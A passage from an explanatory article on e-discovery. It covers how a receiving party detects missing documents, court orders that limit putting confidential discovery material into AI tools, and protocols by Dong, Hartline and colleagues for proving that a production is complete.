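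These results probably exaggerate how often a model would fail on ordinary text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and individual people answered only 91% of the original versions correctly. The test also used short questions rather than document review. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a recipient should be especially careful with scans, handwritten notes and charts.

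### Signs that documents are missing

Software can look for gaps in the production by comparing every document with the others and with outside evidence. Each sign of a gap may have an innocent explanation, which the recipient should consider before complaining to a judge.

| Sign | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without the message it answers | Match the identifiers stored in the emails | The message was privileged or irrelevant, or the company had already deleted it |
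| A month with a sudden drop | Count each custodian's documents by month | The person was on leave or had switched to a chat program |
| An attachment without its email | Compare the attachment names in the emails with the files received | Somebody had saved the file separately |
| A copy held by an outsider | Compare the outsider's files with the production | The company had deleted its own copy before the dispute |
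| A document named in testimony | Search for its title, date and author | The witness remembered it wrongly |

Most emails carry a unique identifier, and a reply usually carries the identifier of the message it answers. A program can look for missing messages by listing every identifier that appears in a reply but belongs to no email in the production. The parties should agree in the discovery protocol to exchange these identifiers, because a production of page images may leave them out. Without them, the recipient can still compare the text quoted in replies with the emails it has.

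A drop in a custodian's monthly count of responsive emails may be due to chance. If the emails arrive at random, a custodian who averages four a month will have none in about 2% of months, and the chance of at least one empty month in three years is nearly half. A drop from 60 emails to 20 would be much harder to attribute to chance, especially if colleagues on the same project were as busy as before.

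Copies held by outsiders are the most useful because they let the recipient estimate recall without the producing party's data. Suppose a supplier responds to a subpoena by handing over 200 responsive emails that it exchanged with the producing party. If 160 of them are also in the production, estimated recall for such emails is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. This works only if the supplier's selection doesn't depend on what is in the production, and if the producing party still had its own copies when it searched.

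The estimate may be too high for the collection as a whole, because emails to outsiders often contain company names and formal descriptions that make them easy to find, while employees writing to each other may use nicknames and abbreviations. The recipient's own correspondence with the producing party is an even less reliable test, since a party that wants to hide documents will take care to produce the ones its opponent already has.

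Testimony can reveal documents that the company never produced. A language model can extract every report, meeting and mailing list that witnesses mention and check the production for each one. The receiving side still has to ask witnesses the right questions, as Broadcom's lawyer did when a Qualcomm employee's answer revealed the missing emails.

A receiving party that documents a gap well can show a judge a specific deficiency, which the plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn couldn't do. Even without a ruling, a complaint may prompt the producing party to check its work. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case brought by a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf. After the relator complained about the productions, the defendants learned that they had overlooked more than 45,000 documents they should have reviewed, partly because of a typing error in their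 search terms. The relator wanted a neutral vendor to repeat the entire collection and review.

The recipient could not have found those 45,000 documents by reading the production more carefully, even with a language model, because they were not in it. All the signs in the table depend on some other trace of the missing documents, such as a reply, a copy or a witness.

### Which AI tools a recipient may use

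A recipient must also check whether it may put the production into an AI tool. Lawsuits often have a protective order, which limits what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) reports that judges increasingly use discovery orders to manage the risks of generative AI without prohibiting its use in litigation.

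Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, V2X, appeared to have put confidential documents into an AI tool. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the US District Court for the District of Colorado ordered him to name the tool. She accepted that work-product protection can cover a self-represented person's use of AI, but Morgan hadn't shown that the tool's name would reveal his thinking.

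Braswell also prohibited both sides from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract meets three conditions:

- The provider may not store or use the information to train or improve its model.
- It may not pass the information to anyone else, except where that is essential to delivering the service.
- It must let the user delete the information on request.

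The user must keep written proof of these terms. Braswell acknowledged that the clause rules out most free and cheap tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She therefore strongly cautioned the parties against marking documents confidential unnecessarily, since each marking prevents such people from using the tools they can afford on that document. Her clause also covers "analytical" AI tools, so a careful recipient would also check the contract for an ordinary TAR platform.

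Mitchell went further in *Jeffries*, a suit by residents near a chemical plant in Kansas City against its past and present owners. An earlier order already restricted the use of AI on confidential documents, and Mitchell extended the restriction to everything produced in discovery. The parties may use closed tools, which keep the data secure and separate, but not open ones that learn from what users submit. The residents may still publish the non-confidential documents on a website or give them to reporters.

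Mitchell had reasons for this apparent inconsistency. A party that produces a privileged document by mistake can't realistically get it back from a model that has trained on it. Uploading the files in bulk might also breach European privacy law and expose information about critical infrastructure. Mitchell also expected that, without the restriction, companies would produce less or black out more. That is a prediction, but it deserves some weight because under-production would hurt recipients most. The residents objected that closed tools would cost them more, but gave no figures.

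A recipient can break such an order without sending a file anywhere. In the Airbnb case, the defendant Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, kept the confidential files on his own hard drive and argued that he had uploaded nothing. As Robinson reports, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files was the same as submitting them to it.

Tillman should have certified beforehand, among other safeguards, that he could delete the files from the tool. He later conceded that he couldn't vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. Wieland permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded the company its expenses for the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case. A recipient should therefore get the provider's deletion terms in writing before letting an agent open the folder.

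### A procedure that could prove completeness

A producing party could prove it had hidden nothing by handing over its whole collection, but that would expose all its irrelevant files. In *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022) looked for a method that delivers every responsive document, reveals as few others as possible, and works even when the two sides don't trust each other.

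That requirement sets it apart from other schemes for limiting disclosure. For example, *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents exchange only the personal records that a request needs. The holder controls the records and approves each release of the originals, so the recipient can't tell whether the holder left something out.

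In the critical points protocol of Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, a trusted third party called Trent holds all the documents. Trent could be the court or a company that already hosts the emails. Trent only does calculations and never judges which documents are responsive. In principle, Trent could be replaced by secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets people calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

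Like a support vector machine, the protocol treats documents as points in space, but it assumes that a straight boundary perfectly separates the responsive ones from the rest. A boundary is consistent with a set of labels if it matches all of them. Usually many boundaries are consistent with the labels so far, and they can classify the remaining documents differently.

The leak operator finds the documents that could still be responsive. If A₊ is the set of documents confirmed as responsive and A₋ the set confirmed as non-responsive, then

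Leak(A₊, A₋) = {x : at least one consistent classifier labels x responsive} ∪ A₋

The result includes A₋ because the recipient has already seen those documents. It also includes A₊, since every consistent classifier labels those documents responsive.

A critical point is a non-responsive document that would be revealed to the recipient even if Trent knew the labels of all the others. If Trent changed the document's label to responsive, a straight boundary could still separate the responsive documents from the non-responsive ones. No calculation can therefore show that the document is non-responsive, so the recipient has to read it.

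The protocol has six steps:

1. The producing party gives Trent all its documents.
2. It tells Trent which ones it considers responsive. Trent treats the rest as non-responsive for now.
3. If no straight boundary fits these labels, Trent sends everything to the receiving party and the protocol ends.
4. Otherwise, Trent works out the critical points and sends them to the receiving party with the documents reported as responsive.
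5. The receiving party labels what it has received, and a court settles any disagreements with the producing party's labels.
6. Trent applies the leak operator to the settled labels and sends the receiving party every document that leaks.

### Ten documents on a line

Suppose ten documents lie on a line, numbered 1 to 10, and 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. A classifier is then a cut-off with all the responsive documents on one side. The table shows what happens when the producing party tells the truth and when it doesn't.

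| Reported as responsive | Sent before the recipient labels anything | Revealed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 and 10 (the truth) | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 9 and 10 (hiding 8) | 8, 9, 10 | All ten |
| 8 and 10 (hiding 9) | All ten | All ten |
| 8 and 9 (hiding 10) | All ten | All ten |
| None | 1, 10 | All ten |
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 (adding 7) | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

If the producing party is honest, document 7 is the only critical point, because the responsive group could begin there. Document 6 isn't critical, since no cut-off could put 6 with the responsive documents and leave 7 out. The recipient reads 7 and confirms that it is non-responsive. Every consistent cut-off now lies between 7 and 8, so documents 1 to 6 must also be non-responsive. They stay private, and the producing party has disclosed only one irrelevant document.

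If the producing party hides document 8, it becomes the critical point and goes to the recipient, who sees that it is responsive. Once the court agrees, Trent has three confirmed responsive documents and no confirmed non-responsive ones. The cut-off could then lie anywhere below 8, even below 1, so all ten documents are disclosed. Hiding 9 or 10 fails sooner, because no single cut-off fits the reported labels and Trent immediately sends the recipient everything.

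Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. Whatever the producing party reports, the recipient receives every responsive document and every true critical point. A lie can therefore only add to the irrelevant documents that the recipient sees. If the producing party leaves a responsive document out of the report, Trent has fewer confirmed labels, so more classifiers remain consistent with them and more documents may leak.

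An honest report reveals only the responsive documents and the critical points, which are the corners of a region that contains all the non-responsive documents. Once the recipient has confirmed the corners, any straight boundary that puts a document from inside the region on the responsive side must also put at least one corner there.

No procedure can reveal less and still guarantee completeness. If the recipient never saw document 7, it couldn't tell whether the producing party was being honest or hiding that the document was responsive.

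For a large collection, the parties would run the protocol on a sample. The recipient would train a classifier on the resulting labels, and Trent would apply it to the whole collection and send the recipient the documents it selected. With a support vector machine, the outcome is the same as if one honest party had labelled the entire sample and trained the classifier. The guarantee of completeness covers only the sample, and recall on the full collection depends on how good the classifier is.

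### What happens when the assumptions fail

The protocol requires the producing party to give Trent everything. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan consider this less demanding than the current duty to hand over responsive documents, because it involves no discretion. A party couldn't excuse a missing file by saying it had thought the file was irrelevant. That would make it easier to punish a known omission, but it wouldn't help anyone find one.

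The producing party in the example could withhold document 8 from Trent and report 9 and 10 as responsive. The recipient would then get 7, 9 and 10, confirm that 7 is non-responsive, and have no reason to suspect that a document is missing. If an email provider acted as Trent, it would be harder to hide messages on the provider's servers, but no harder to hide files on a laptop, like the Qualcomm emails.

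Privilege creates another gap. The producing party must remove privileged documents before Trent sends out any that nobody has read, so it could hide a damaging document by wrongly claiming privilege. The recipient would have to challenge that claim in the usual way.

Perfect separation is an even less realistic assumption. Suppose document 3 is also responsive, perhaps an oddly worded email that the software places among the irrelevant ones. If the producing party honestly reports 3, 8, 9 and 10, no cut-off fits and the recipient sees all ten documents. If it hides 3 and reports the others, the recipient sees only 7, 8, 9 and 10. The producing party therefore benefits from lying, and ordinary software would also tend to miss the unusual document it hides.

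Using more features makes perfect separation more likely, but the recipient also sees more irrelevant documents. When features outnumber documents, a straight boundary can usually fit any set of labels, so every non-responsive document is a critical point and the protocol reveals the entire sample. The classifiers in Cormack and Grossman's 2014 study used about a million features, far more than the number of documents in any affordable sample.

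Finally, the protocol assumes that a court can settle every disagreement correctly. Critical points are often borderline documents, and even professional readers choose sets of relevant documents that overlap by less than half. If the recipient in the example argues that document 7 is responsive and the court agrees, no confirmed non-responsive document remains and all ten leak. An honest difference of opinion thus exposes as many of the producing party's documents as concealment would, which gives the recipient a reason to dispute every borderline document.

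### A version that tolerates mistakes

Dong, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols*, drop the requirement of perfect separation and allow for labelling mistakes. Their method runs inside CAL. In each round of their experiments, Trent selects the 1,000 highest-scoring unread documents and arranges them by score, which puts them on a line. One version of the check then works like this:

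1. The producing party labels all 1,000.
2. Trent finds the cut-off score that fits these labels with the fewest errors.
3. Trent sends the recipient every document labelled responsive and every document above the cut-off.
4. Trent goes down the remaining documents in order of score and sends a random selection, with each document less likely to be included than the one before.
5. The recipient labels what it receives, and a court settles disagreements.
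6. If the court finds that the producing party labelled a responsive document as non-responsive, Trent sends the recipient the whole batch.

The chance of sending the i-th document below the cut-off is c/i, or 100% where c/i is more than 1, and

c = (2 + 2 × errors / k) × ln(1/δ)

Here "errors" is the number of the producing party's labels that don't fit the cut-off, δ is the accepted risk that the check fails, and k sets how many extra errors the check tolerates. With no errors and the experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and k = 1, c is about 9.2. The recipient is then certain to see the first nine documents below the cut-off, and has a 9% chance of seeing the 100th and a 2% chance of seeing the 500th. If 900 documents fall below the cut-off, the recipient sees about 50 of them, or about 210 if there are five errors.

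With these settings, the check guarantees a minimum recall within the batch with 99% probability. If the batch contains 100 responsive documents and even the best cut-off would misplace five documents, recall is at least 95%. The producing party could still hide up to five responsive documents, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it might hide one far from the cut-off with little risk. This is a serious weakness because the most damaging email may look unlike the other responsive documents.

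The penalty may also be too small to deter concealment. The theorem about the producing party's best strategy assumes that the party weighs the harm from disclosing each responsive document against the loss of privacy from disclosing each non-responsive one. In a batch with 100 responsive and 900 non-responsive documents, the theorem applies only if the party considers disclosing a responsive document less than nine times as harmful as disclosing a non-responsive one. A company with an email that could lose it the case might risk exposing 900 non-responsive documents to keep that email hidden, so court sanctions would still have to provide most of the deterrent.

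Dong and colleagues simulated reviews for two requests from the 2009 TREC exercise, one about prepay deals and the other about deals under an accounting rule. They compared their method with showing the recipient every document that the producing party labels. The version described above disclosed up to 50% fewer irrelevant documents with the same recall. Another version, in which the producing party reports only a cut-off, disclosed up to 75% fewer, but recall fell by as much as 10%.

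Even the better figure would mean disclosing many irrelevant documents. After 30 rounds on the request about prepay deals, the producing party would have labelled 30,000 documents, of which at most 2,154 were responsive. A quarter of the irrelevant ones would be about 7,000.

The simulations assumed an honest producing party, so they measure the burden of the check but not how often it catches cheating. The mathematical guarantees apply to a single batch, not to a whole CAL review. The method still needs Trent to receive every document and a court to rule on disputed labels.

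Parties could adopt the sampling method without the rest of the protocol. MSL's disclosure of its training documents in Da Silva Moore came close to the full disclosure that Dong and colleagues use for comparison. A party unwilling to disclose that much could show its opponent the rejected documents just below the cut-off, where the effects of a narrow reading of the request are most likely to appear, and a sample of the rest that includes fewer documents further down the ranking. The recipient should ask for a separate random sample from the bottom of the ranking, where an unusual document is most likely to be.
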